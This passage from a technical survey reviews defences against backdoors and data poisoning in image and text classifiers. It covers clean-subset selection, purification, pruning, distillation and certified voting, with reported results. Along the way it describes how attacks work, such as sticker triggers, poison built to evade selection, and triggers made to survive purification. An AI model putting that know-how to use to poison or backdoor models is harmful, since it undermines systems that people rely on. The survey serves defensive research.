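The scores from a single run depend on the random order of the batches, so the defender repeats the process five times. Each run scores a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. The defender averages each image's five scores and takes the highest-scoring images from each class.

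The repetition and the alterations both matter. In a test with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, one run could select 1,550 images before the first poisoned one appeared, five runs 5,170, and ten runs only slightly more, at 5,330. Without the alterations, the figure was only 280.

### Results

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 for each of twelve attacks, and none were poisoned. It did equally well on traffic signs, faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the selection stayed free of poisoned images when the poisoned share rose to about 40%. At 50%, where poisoned images are no longer a minority, the selection contained 24% to 63% as many of them as a random selection.

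Zeng and colleagues then used the selected images to repair traffic-sign models that had a patch backdoor. The table gives the ASR when different sets of 1,000 images were used for the repair.

| Repair set | I-BAU: ASR (%) | Neural Cleanse: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.43 | 97.43 |
| Known to be clean | 12.58 | 18.83 |
| Random choice from the poisoned data | 96.55 | 62.67 |
| Selected by Meta-Sift | 10.65 | 16.42 |

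The selected images worked slightly better than images known to be clean. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Meta-Sift tends to select images whose content is easy to recognise, and that this helps both methods imitate the trigger more accurately. However, the comparison doesn't include clean accuracy, and a set of unusually clear images may cover the task less well. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for a clean subset that contains enough of the information in the clean data.

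Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset. On the traffic signs, its selection stayed nearly free of poisoned images up to about 2,000 images when the poisoned images had a faint trigger and correct labels. That is too few images to train a good new model but enough for many repairs. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) passes the clean images it selects to repair methods such as Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

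### Attacks on Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues tested their method, Meta-Sift, against an attacker who knows how it works and has the whole dataset. In one test, they altered the poisoned images so that a model trained on clean data had almost no loss on them. In another, they altered the images to get high scores from five trained copies of Meta-Sift, and those copies then selected only poisoned images for the target class. But new copies trained on the altered data, as the defender's would be, again selected 1,000 clean images.

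Some of the alterations also ruined the attack, which weakens these tests. The faint trigger with correct labels had an ASR of 100% before the alterations and below 10% afterwards, so excluding that poison is weak evidence. The patch is better evidence because its ASR stayed at around 90%. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether someone could design poison that both works and gets through the selection.

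The closest thing to an independent test of Meta-Sift is in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026). They used it as an ordinary filter, discarding the 1,000 lowest-scoring images from a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisoned ones. This removed at most 105 of the 500 on average. On Tiny-ImageNet it removed about 3 of 250, as many as random choice would.

This result counts strongly against using Meta-Sift as a filter, but it is weak evidence about its intended use, selecting clean examples. The highest-scoring images may still be free of poison even if the lowest-scoring ones include many odd but clean photographs, and Han and colleagues did not check the top 1,000.

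### Using Meta-Sift without labels

Meta-Sift computes its weights from the loss, which requires labels. A defender with unlabelled images would have to use the suspect model's predictions as labels. No published test covers this case, so what follows is inference.

Meta-Sift might still separate ordinary triggered images from clean ones. The suspect model labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit", so the image has both a trigger and a false label, the kind of poison that Meta-Sift separates best. Meta-Sift trains its own classifier from scratch, and if that classifier learns mainly from clean signs, it should predict "stop" and have a high loss on the "speed limit" label. The suspect model's ordinary mistakes would also produce high losses, but discarding those images does little harm.

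The assumption that poison is a minority becomes much harder to satisfy, because the suspect model puts all the triggered images into one class. Suppose a set has 2,500 traffic signs in 43 classes, or about 58 per class, and 25 of them have the sticker. If the model labels those 25 "speed limit", they make up 1% of the set but about 30% of that class. About 60 stickered signs, or 2.4% of the set, would be a majority of the class.

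Selection can also require a large unlabelled set. If Meta-Sift can safely select 5% of a set, a defender who wants 2,500 repair images needs about 50,000 unlabelled ones. If the images belong to none of the model's classes, the suspect model's predictions are arbitrary, so a high loss is only weak evidence about whether an image contains a trigger.

### A few verified examples

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, doesn't use class labels in its score. The defender needs a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this set had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in total.

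Training a classifier on 22 examples would mostly memorise them. SAGE therefore compares each untrusted image with the verified ones, using an encoder trained on another dataset. For an image x, the poison score is:

score(x) = Σ_j g_j × exp(τ × sim(x, x_j)) ÷ Σ_j exp(τ × sim(x, x_j))

Here x_j is a verified image, g_j is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, and τ controls how much more weight the closest images get in the score. SAGE discards x if the score is at least 0.5.

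With 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, an image has to be noticeably closer to the poisoned ones to reach that score. If it is equally similar to all the examples within each group, its similarity to the poisoned ones has to exceed its similarity to the clean ones by at least ln(10) ÷ τ. The paper gives two values of τ for what seems to be the same encoder, about 13 and about 3.5, so the minimum difference is 0.18 or 0.65 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

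The encoder is trained on CIFAR-100, a labelled collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It learns to place images of the same class close together by predicting each image's class from the image's similarity to a reference group. SAGE therefore needs a second, labelled dataset that the defender trusts, even though the untrusted images can be unlabelled. CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10, and Han and colleagues expect worse results on images of a different kind, such as medical scans.

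SAGE was first tested against attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. On CIFAR-10, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded no more than 2% of the training set. About 35% to 51% of the discarded images were clean. New models trained on the remaining data misclassified the chosen image in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with 30% without a defence.

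Backdoors were harder to remove. The table shows new models trained before and after filtering, with four triggers on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images.

| Trigger | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised faint pattern | 91.2 → 13.1 | 95.2 → 92.8 |
| Patch | 89.7 → 27.2 | 94.7 → 94.9 |
| Overlay | 93.8 → 46.2 | 94.7 → 94.7 |
| Stripes | 93.7 → 34.0 | 94.5 → 94.0 |

Another filter, FLARE, reached an ASR between 4.5% and 10.2%, but it discarded so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

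The remaining backdoors suggest that the images SAGE selects aren't clean enough to use as a repair set. Even in the easier tests, about 20 poisoned images could remain among roughly 49,000, so a random draw of 2,500 would contain about one on average. A defender could select only the images with the lowest scores instead of keeping everything below 0.5, but Han and colleagues did not test that.

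The small verified set also has to be well chosen. When the researchers picked its clean images at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE discarded roughly ten times as many clean images and needed about five poisoned examples to find most of the poison. They did not test what happens if the expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one, a real possibility given how badly the 48 inspectors did.

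The poisoned examples may be the hardest to obtain. A company that has investigated an accident might have a photograph of the stickered sign, but a defender who only suspects a backdoor has no such example to show the expert. The poisoned images in the experiments also all came from one class, while in a contaminated repair set the sticker could be on any kind of sign. Since the encoder groups images by class, it may not place a stickered warning sign near a verified stickered stop sign.

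### Comparing trusted and untrusted images

DePuD needs some trusted images, but no class labels or images known to be poisoned. As Feng, Li and colleagues describe it, the defender marks every labelled image 0 and every unlabelled image 1, then trains a model to tell the two groups apart. Strong regularisation limits how closely the model can fit its data, so it learns only conspicuous differences. A patch that appears only in the unlabelled group is one such difference, so images with the patch get scores extremely close to 1, which separates them from the rest.

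The same regularisation probably explains why DePuD missed the researchers' own faint trigger, which changed no pixel by more than 27 of the 255 brightness levels.

DePuD compares the groups only as images, so a defender could use trusted unlabelled photographs in place of the labelled group. However, both groups have to come from similar sources. If the trusted images are daylight photographs from one camera and the others come from the web, the model can tell them apart even when no image contains a trigger. ABD's channel-shuffling score avoids this problem because it uses the suspect model instead of a trusted set.

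### Purifying images before repair

A defender can try to destroy any trigger by altering every image instead of looking for the triggered ones. Blurring damages small patterns but also removes details that the model needs. *SemPurify* blurs each image and then restores the details with an image generator.

Before the image is blurred, a separate model describes it with a list of tags, such as "church", "tower" and "cloudy", and a feature vector. The generator, based on Stable Diffusion, then redraws the image using the blurred version for the layout and the tags and features for the content. In the paper's example, a patch meant to make a church be classified as a dog adds two tags, but neither is related to dogs. The method depends on the patch not adding tags for the attacker's target class, and the defender has to trust the tagging model.

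SemPurify is designed to clean inputs before they reach a backdoored model. The table gives averages over five triggers, without and with purification. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on triggered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.89 → 1.19 | 89.36 → 86.29 | 10.08 → 85.00 |
| Traffic signs | 99.77 → 2.35 | 98.08 → 90.81 | 5.90 → 85.76 |
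| Imagenette | 89.92 → 3.18 | 86.15 → 83.71 | 18.82 → 82.57 |

Neither Pang and colleagues nor the SemPurify researchers tried purifying a repair set before distillation, but these results allow a rough estimate. If 25 of 2,500 traffic signs have a trigger and 2.35% of triggers survive, the suspect model will on average assign fewer than one of the 25 to the target class. It will classify most of the others correctly, and those images may help the student learn to ignore whatever is left of the sticker. At half a second per image on a data-centre graphics card, purifying the set would take about 21 minutes.

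The estimate is optimistic because the ASR counts only the model's top answer, while distillation copies all the probabilities. If a blurred sticker still raises the probability of "speed limit" to 30%, purification counts as a success, but the student learns part of the backdoor.

Purification also makes the teacher less accurate. On the traffic signs, the teacher would misclassify about 230 of the clean images instead of about 50, and the student would learn those mistakes. The drop is especially large for models whose backdoor is triggered by a slight warp of the image. Their accuracy on purified clean signs fell to 81.6%, and the attack still worked 5.7% of the time.

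An attacker can also design a trigger to survive redrawing. Xiang and colleagues consider someone who uses Stable Diffusion to add artificial images to a small training set. The attacker places the trigger in the model's internal representation of the image partway through generation. The remaining steps turn the trigger into ordinary-looking detail, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

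The researchers tested this trigger against DataElixir, an earlier purification method that also uses an image generator.

| Dataset | ASR without purification (%) | ASR with purification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | 98.27 | 78.28 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 100 images per class | 72.44 | 51.20 |
| Faces, 100 images per class | 97.56 | 81.50 |

A likely reason is that purifiers of this kind remove patterns that an image generator would not produce, and a generator produced this trigger. SemPurify might have the same weakness, since it also uses Stable Diffusion and takes guidance from features of the original image. But DataElixir is the weaker method. In the SemPurify experiments, an ordinary noise overlay on Imagenette still had an ASR of 96.66% after DataElixir, compared with 0.28% after SemPurify.

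## Repair methods that accept contaminated data

Selection and purification are meant to give the defender a clean repair set. Other methods leave the triggered images in the data and either limit the harm those images do or use them to locate the backdoor.

### Hiding the trigger from the labelling model

Plain self-training fails on contaminated data because the suspect model gives triggered images the attacker's label. Pal and colleagues therefore alter some of the images before the model labels them, cropping each one to a random half, enlarging that half to full size and flipping it top to bottom.

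Their triggers are 5 × 5 pixel patches in the lower right corner, and most random crops of half an image miss that corner. If a crop includes the patch, the vertical flip moves it to the top of the image, where it never appeared in training. A left-to-right flip would probably do less, because ordinary training already included such flips, which taught the model to respond to the patch in either bottom corner.

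The model labels the altered copy, then trains on the original image with that label. A stop sign with a sticker might get the label "stop" or, since half a sign is hard to read, "warning". Either way, the model trains on the sticker with a label other than "speed limit", which weakens the backdoor.

However, a model classifies only about 20% of such altered images correctly. To limit these errors, Pal and colleagues alter only the images that originally had labels and let the model label the unlabelled images unaltered. Triggered images among the unlabelled ones therefore still get the attacker's label.

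The table shows the results, with "before" referring to the suspect model. The counts of triggered images follow from the poisoning rates. In the last two rows, the labelled data is all of CIFAR-10 and the unlabelled data is 500,000 extra photographs.

| Trigger and contamination of the unlabelled part | Triggered images, labelled part | Triggered images, unlabelled part | ASR, before → after (%) | Clean accuracy, before → after (%) |
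|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch, 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 100 → 2.40 | 81.65 → 73.37 |
| Colour patch, 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 100 → 4.98 | 81.45 → 71.49 |
| Grey patch, 10% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100 → 75.02 | 81.65 → 70.45 |
| Colour patch, 10% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100 → 50.90 | 81.45 → 70.42 |
| Grey patch on correctly labelled images, 25% of the target class | 500 | 1,000 | 99.63 → 44.90 | 82.45 → 73.39 |
| Grey patch, 1%, extra photographs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 → 14.41 | 94.32 → 84.81 |
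| Colour patch, 1%, extra photographs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 → 14.33 | 94.70 → 84.19 |

The method works well at 1% contamination and poorly at 10%, possibly because of the ratio of harmful to harmless triggered images. Triggered images in the labelled part mostly get harmless labels, while those in the unlabelled part get the attacker's label. The ASR ends below 5% with 0.4 harmful images for every harmless one, at about 14% when the numbers are equal, at 45% at two to one, and at 51% to 75% at four to one. This pattern is only suggestive, because the results come from different networks and attacks, and Pal and colleagues do not discuss the ratio.

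If it holds, a defender with no labels could use the method too. Self-training never uses the original labels, so the defender could choose at random which images to alter. Altering half of them would make the two groups of triggered images equal in size at any contamination rate, but would also give the student many more wrong labels.

Accuracy is already a serious problem. With the extra photographs, the model misclassified 15.2% of clean images, up from 5.7%. About half of that increase comes from plain self-training, and the rest from the alterations.

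The choice of alteration also depended on knowledge of the trigger, which a defender lacks. Pal and colleagues applied about 30 alterations to triggered test images and found that the effect varied widely. Cropping and flipping suited their triggers, which were all patches in one corner, but a trigger made of stripes or a faint overlay would still cover any half of the picture.

### Clusters in place of the suspect model's first labels

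Pal and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't use the suspect model for the first round of labels. They train an encoder on all the images with SimCLR, a standard method that needs no labels. It teaches the encoder to produce similar features for two random alterations of the same image and different features for different images. They then sort the features into ten clusters and give every image the most common label in its cluster. Self-training continues as before.

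An attacker who has mislabelled a tenth of the images should lose most of these votes. In the only test, which used the grey patch and a 10% poisoning rate, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.92% and accuracy fell from 81.65% to 71.95%.

That is far better than cropping and flipping achieved at 10%, but this attack was easy for the method to counter. The patch appeared on images from many classes, so little in the training pushed the encoder to group them together. Saha and colleagues' attack on encoders puts the trigger on images from a single class and needs no false labels. Pal and colleagues call their result preliminary and did not test that kind of attack.

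*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) hides parts of the image more selectively. It gets neutral responses to triggered inputs from the backdoored model itself by masking the pieces of the image that most influence the model's answer, which often include the trigger. With 45% of the pieces masked, three backdoored models kept 89% to 91% of their normal score on a test of questions about images. But if the attacker wants the model to refuse to answer, masking 75% of the image may cause a refusal even without a trigger.

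### Using incoming attacks to find the backdoor

Once a model is in use, an attacker may send it triggered images. Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, use these images to find the neurons responsible for the backdoor. In their setting, the defender has the suspect model and about 100 unlabelled incoming images, some triggered, but no clean dataset.

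The defender first has to find some of the triggered images. For each image in the batch, the detector temporarily removes neurons that respond strongly to that image but matter little to the model's answers on the whole batch. It then counts how many of the 100 answers change. Suppose ten of the images show stickered signs. Removing the neurons chosen for one of them is likely to disable the backdoor, which also changes the answers for the other nine. Removing those chosen for an ordinary image changes only some of the answers for ordinary images. The detector treats the six images with the highest counts as triggered.

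The next step is to measure how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor. Removing neurons one at a time can give a misleading answer. If either of two neurons is enough to make the model read a stickered sign as "speed limit", removing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing credit among players, avoids this problem. The defender removes neurons in many random orders and averages the effect of each one:

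φ_i = average over orders of [V(just before removing neuron i) − V(just after)]

Here V is the measure of interest, such as the ASR. In the example, whichever of the two neurons goes second gets the full 100 points, so each averages 50. Computing this exactly for thousands of neurons would take far too long, so Guan and colleagues use about 40 random orders and stop going through each one once the model's performance has collapsed.

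The defender computes two values for every neuron. The first measures the neuron's contribution to the attack on the six flagged images, using the suspect model's own answers as labels because they are the behaviour the defender wants to remove. The second measures its contribution to the model's answers on the whole batch, averaging the absolute size of each effect so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. The defender then permanently removes the neurons that contribute a lot to the attack but little to the model's answers overall.

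The table shows averages over the attacks, which included patches, overlays, stripes and a warp. A tenth of the incoming images had the trigger.

| Network and images | Attacks | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 88.18 → 2.32 | 92.31 → 89.67 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 85.40 → 2.64 | 89.88 → 87.57 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 6 | 99.01 → 2.11 | 54.31 → 50.12 |

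On the first of these, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an ASR of 12.65% and Fine-Pruning left one of 66.09%, even though both had 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images). A set of 100 images, some of them poisoned, was therefore more useful than 2,500 clean images, as long as the defender could tell which were poisoned.

### When detection fails or no attack arrives

The method tolerates flagging a few clean images by mistake. When only five of the 100 images had the trigger, at least one of the six flagged images must have been clean, but the average attack success rate (ASR) on VGG-19 was still 2.79%, compared with 1.74% at a contamination rate of 20%.

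The repair fails when its detector fails completely. When Guan and colleagues replaced the flagged images with randomly chosen ones, the average ASR was 65.23%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.31% to 83.73%. They also tried an existing detector, TeCo, which checks how consistently a prediction survives different image corruptions. TeCo worked as well as their own detector on ResNet-18, but on VGG-19 it was no better than guessing, and the repair left an ASR of 65.59%. Accuracy on VGG-19 was 87.45%, almost the same as after the successful repair, so a defender who checked only accuracy would not notice the failure.

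All of these experiments included some triggered images. If the data contained none, the detector would still flag the six highest-scoring images, and the defender would remove neurons based on clean images. The closest test, which used random images, suggests that the model would lose accuracy and keep most of its backdoor. A model that never had a backdoor would lose accuracy without any benefit.

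For rare attacks, Guan and colleagues pool 20 batches and use both detectors. When 1% of the images contained the trigger, this left an average ASR of 5.70% and lowered accuracy by almost eight points. Pooling does not help against an attacker who uses the trigger only once, because there are no other triggered images to collect.

Some repair methods prune the model but do not fine-tune it on the images that their detector considers clean. Fine-tuning might restore some accuracy, but if the detector missed even a very small number of triggered images, training on them could preserve the backdoor. Pruning avoids this risk because it never trains the model to reproduce the labels of those images.

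### Distilling away from the teacher's answers

*BeDKD* also uses poisoned examples against the backdoor, but the defender finds them in the original training set. The experiments use text classifiers. In one attack on a film-review classifier, the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie" makes the model classify any review containing it as negative.

To find poisoned examples, the defender trains a copy of the suspect model on wrongly labelled clean ones. This copy largely keeps the backdoor, so it still agrees with the original on triggered reviews. The defender measures the disagreement on each training example x as the average difference between the two models' probabilities:

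d(x) = (1 / number of classes) × Σ_k |original[k] − copy[k]|

An example with a difference below about 0.1 counts as poisoned. The defender collects 32 of these and then distils the suspect model into a second copy of itself, alternating between two losses:

L_clean = 0.3 × L_label + 0.7 × L_match

L_poisoned = −(0.3 × L_label + 0.7 × L_match)

L_label is the classification error, and L_match measures how far the student's outputs and internal features are from the teacher's. On clean examples, the student learns to give the correct label and imitate the teacher. On poisoned examples, the minus sign reverses both aims, so the student moves away from the attacker's label and the teacher's answer.

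The reversed loss accounts for most of the drop in ASR. Ordinary distillation with the same clean examples left an average ASR of 92.91% over six attacks on film reviews, as Pang and colleagues' slope formula would predict for a student that starts as an exact copy. With the reversed loss, the ASR fell from 95.95% to 1.79%, and the student needed no random reset. Average accuracy hardly changed on film reviews or on two other collections, although accuracy under individual attacks fell by up to three points.

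Because 32 poisoned examples are enough, the detector can miss many others. On film reviews it missed 42% of the examples whose trigger was a sentence structure and 50% of those whose trigger was a poetic style. False alarms matter more. Averaged over the six attacks, the detector caught about 79% of poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. From these rates it is possible to estimate how many of the flagged examples would really be poisoned:

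| Poisoned share of the training set | Estimated poisoned share of flagged examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 1% | 39% |

The experiments that varied the poisoning rate used 5% and 10%, at which most flagged examples are probably poisoned. At 1%, the reversed loss would mostly push the student away from correct answers, unless the defender chose a stricter threshold.

The main experiments use 320 clean labelled examples per class, but these can come from a different source. In a test on offensive-language detection, the average attack success rate (ASR) was still only 1.02% when the defender used a different collection of hate speech, and 1.54% when the defender used text written by GPT-4o.

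But these examples have to be clean. If one of them contained the trigger, the defender would give it a wrong label and so train the copy to ignore the trigger. The copy would then disagree with the original on poisoned examples, and *BeDKD* treats disagreement as a sign that an example is clean. The paper does not test this case.

### Training a new model on the poisoned set

*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MeCa, a method that needs no clean examples. It trains a new model on a labelled training set that may contain poisoned examples, rather than repairing the suspect model.

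MeCa relies on the observation that a backdoored model's answer to a poisoned image is unusually hard to change. It replaces a random part of each image with a pattern designed to increase the model's error, then measures how much the model's probabilities shift. A stickered sign often remains a "speed limit" sign because the sticker alone decides the answer. The method then works in four steps:

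1. It takes the images whose probabilities shift most, which are probably clean, and trains the model to get them wrong. It continues to train the model normally on the rest.
2. It repeats this with more and more images, until the model has lost most of its ordinary ability and responds mainly to the trigger.
3. It treats every image that this model misclassifies as clean, and trains a new model on those images.
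4. As an option, the new model relabels the remaining images and trains on them as well.

Pu and colleagues support the first step with a theorem, but it covers a simplified model in the limit where there are as many poisoned images as clean ones. The experiments used far less poison. With 5% of the training set poisoned, they gave these averages over five attacks, without the optional last step:

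| Images | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.36 → 0.53 | 87.12 → 85.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.36 → 0.22 | 60.62 → 58.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.80 → 0.00 | 38.79 → 37.86 |
| Imagenette | 84.28 → 0.00 | 94.14 → 70.20 |

On CIFAR-10, the ASR also stayed at zero when 10% to 20% of the data was poisoned, and against three attacks designed to make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. On a clean training set, MeCa lowered accuracy by about two points.

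The loss of 24 points on Imagenette is much larger. Pu and colleagues attribute it to the dataset having fewer than 10,000 training images, so that discarding even a few hurts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because plain fine-tuning discards no images and still ended at 68.09%.

The ASR of exactly 0.00% for four of the five attacks is also suspiciously low. The new CIFAR-10 models misclassified about 15% of clean images. If these mistakes were spread evenly, about 1.7% of images from other classes would end up in the target class even without a backdoor.

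One possible reason is that MeCa discards too many clean images of the target class. The model from the second step tends to predict that class, so it classifies those images correctly, and MeCa treats them as poisoned. A new model trained on few speed-limit signs will rarely predict "speed limit", whether or not the sign has a sticker. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes this problem in HARVEY, a closely related method that also trains a strongly backdoored model to pick out poisoned data. HARVEY goes back to an earlier version of that model, which still has some ability on the ordinary task, and uses it to recover clean images of the target class. Most of the attacks tested used 10% poison. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY lowered the average ASR from 99.99% to 0.85%, while accuracy fell only from 93.73% to 93.56%.

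Against the warp, HARVEY's filter left about 73 of 5,000 poisoned images in the training set, but the new model's ASR was only 1.22%. A model trained from scratch can evidently tolerate a number of triggered images that would be dangerous in a repair. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* does not try to separate poisoned from clean images. It trains on the most informative examples, which puts more weight on the ordinary task than on the backdoor. The process takes about as long as a normal training run.

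### What each method still has to trust

None of the four main methods needs a large clean set, but each replaces that requirement with another one.

| Method | Data the defender uses | What has to hold | Change in clean accuracy | Contamination tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues' crop and flip | A partly labelled set, poisoned in both parts | The alteration hides the trigger | 8 to 11 points lower | 1% to 10% of the unlabelled part |
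| Guan and colleagues' pruning | About 100 unlabelled incoming images | Triggered images arrive and the detector finds them | 2 to 4 points lower on average, 8 at 1% contamination | 1% to 20% of incoming images |
| *BeDKD* | The poisoned training set and a few hundred labelled examples per class | The labelled examples are clean | Almost none on average | 5% to 10% of the training set |
| MeCa | The poisoned training set with its labels | Poisoned images resist perturbation more than clean ones | 1 to 2 points lower, 24 on Imagenette | 0% to 20% of the training set |

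*BeDKD* and MeCa both need the original training set, so neither helps someone who has downloaded a finished model. They suit a company that trained a model on data from the web and later became suspicious. *BeDKD* keeps that model but needs a few trusted labels, while MeCa doesn't assume that any particular example is clean but requires training again. Of the four methods, only Guan and colleagues' works as published for a defender with a downloaded model and unlabelled images.

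Pal and colleagues' method, which hides triggers, gets worse as the number of triggered images rises, while Guan and colleagues' method, which looks for triggers, gets worse as that number falls. A defender who doesn't know the contamination rate therefore cannot tell which is safer. Apart from MeCa's test on clean data, none of the experiments uses a contamination rate below 1%, although much less poison was enough to weaken PAR's repair of CLIP.

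## What can be proved and what tests can show

Almost all the evidence on label-free repair consists of measured attack success rates (ASRs), which cover only the triggers and images tested. If a repaired traffic-sign model ignores a yellow sticker on all of 1,000 test photographs, we can be 95% confident that its true ASR for that sticker on similar photographs is below about 0.3%, but we learn nothing about how it responds to a blue sticker.

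A theorem can cover every possible trigger, including ones nobody has thought of, but it applies only where its assumptions hold. A certificate guarantees that a single prediction would stay the same even if an attacker had changed up to a given number of training examples.

Only measurements support the claim that the distillation methods of Pang, Saha, Han and their colleagues remove backdoors. No theorem shows that the student model will be free of the backdoor, since it can reach zero loss on clean images and still have it.

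### Certificates from a majority vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits an attacker's influence by dividing a labelled training set into k parts and training a separate base model on each. The base models vote on every new input. A fixed function of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example affects only that part and the base model trained on it.

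Suppose the class with the most votes, c, has n_c votes and another class, b, has n_b. The worst thing one changed example can do is move a vote from c to b, which shrinks the gap between them by two. After ρ changes, the gap is still at least:

n_c − n_b − 2ρ

Class c wins as long as this is at least 0, if ties go to c, or at least 1, if ties go to b. The number of changes the prediction can tolerate is therefore:

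ρ = ⌊(n_c − n_b − t) ÷ 2⌋

Here t is 0 if ties go to c and 1 if they go to b, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the defender uses the rival that gives the smallest ρ.

For example, suppose 50 base models vote on a stop sign with a sticker on it, with 32 votes for "stop" and 18 for "speed limit". If ties go to "stop", the prediction tolerates 7 changes, which could at worst produce a tie at 25 to 25. An eighth could make it 24 to 26. If ties go to "speed limit", the prediction tolerates only 6 changes.

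The definition of a change depends on the version of the method. Plain DPA counts added and removed examples, so altering an existing example counts as two changes, and 7 changes allow only 3 altered examples. In the semi-supervised version, SS-DPA, the attacker can change labels but not images, so 7 changes mean 7 altered labels.

The defender can use the bound without the original, unpoisoned training set. If an attacker altered at most 7 labels, the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given with the original labels. That answer could still be wrong, because the certificate does not rule out ordinary mistakes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that these certificates cover backdoors only if the trigger would not also fool a model trained without poison.

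### A proof that depends on clean unlabelled images

Plain DPA loses a lot of accuracy because each base model learns from a small share of the data. SS-DPA trains each base model on all the images, but only with the labels from its own share. For at least half of the test images, the prediction would stay correct after the number of changes shown in the table.

| Images | Method | Base models | Clean accuracy (%) | Changes tolerated |
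|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DPA | 50 | 70.16 | 9 added or removed images |
| CIFAR-10 | SS-DPA | 50 | 90.89 | 25 labels |
| CIFAR-10 | SS-DPA | 1,000 | 89.02 | 392 labels |
| Traffic signs | DPA | 50 | 89.20 | 20 added or removed images |
| Traffic signs | SS-DPA | 50 | 97.09 | 25 labels |
| Traffic signs | SS-DPA | 400 | 95.80 | 176 labels |

No certificate can exceed half the number of base models, so the 25 labels in the table are the maximum for an ensemble of 50.

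The better numbers depend on a much stronger assumption, that the images themselves are clean. In the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign experiments, Levine and Feizi first train one encoder on all the images, then train a simple classifier on its features for each part of the training data. If an attacker alters one image, the encoder may change, and that can change all 50 votes. The bound then no longer applies, because it holds only when each change affects one vote.

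Adding an image causes a second problem because SS-DPA sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn. A new image near the start of the list moves every later one to a different part, so nearly all the base models are trained on different sets of labels.

SS-DPA's guarantee therefore covers an attacker who falsifies labels and leaves the images alone. It doesn't cover one who alters correctly labelled images, for example by putting a sticker on speed-limit signs. Plain DPA covers both attacks, but its guarantee on CIFAR-10 is limited to 9 changes, which amount to 4 altered images out of 50,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues used about 100 for their attacks on semi-supervised learning.

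A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true and DPA's base models learn from data as efficiently as possible, DPA comes within a constant factor of that limit.

### Certifying a repair

DPA and SS-DPA certify the training of new models, so they do not repair a finished one. A defender who has downloaded a model usually does not have the training set that these methods divide.

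In principle, the same vote could protect a repair set. The defender would divide the unlabelled images into 50 parts, distil a separate student on each and combine their predictions by vote. The teacher is fixed, so each added image would affect only one student and the bound would hold. Levine and Feizi do not propose this, and it has two serious drawbacks.

Splitting 2,500 images among 50 students would give each student only 50 images. All 50 students would have to agree for the ensemble to tolerate 25 added images with triggers. Even then, the certificate would guarantee only that the ensemble gives the same answer as it would have after a repair with clean images. Because all the students start from the same backdoored weights, the ensemble will still have the backdoor if a clean repair doesn't remove it.

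### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The defender treats the suspect model as a black box and uses its answers to build a new model, or to compute a new answer to one input. The result has to be essentially the same whichever backdoor the attacker chose.

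The attacker chooses the suspect model and the inputs to attack, but does not control the population the data comes from. The model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few correctly labelled examples. The correct answers also have to follow a simple enough rule, and the theorems cover three kinds of rule.

The first kind applies to yes-or-no features. Suppose a tax office buys a model that decides which returns to audit. Each return has n features, coded as −1 for yes and 1 for no, and the correct rule is to audit (−1) only if the first two features are both present. As a formula, the rule is:

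h(x) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

Every function of such features has a formula like this, a sum of products with a coefficient for each. The theorem covers rules whose nonzero coefficients all have a size of at least some number τ, which is ½ here. Small decision trees also qualify. The defender works in three steps:

1. Query the suspect model and list the products that have large coefficients in it, using a known procedure called the Goldreich–Levin algorithm.
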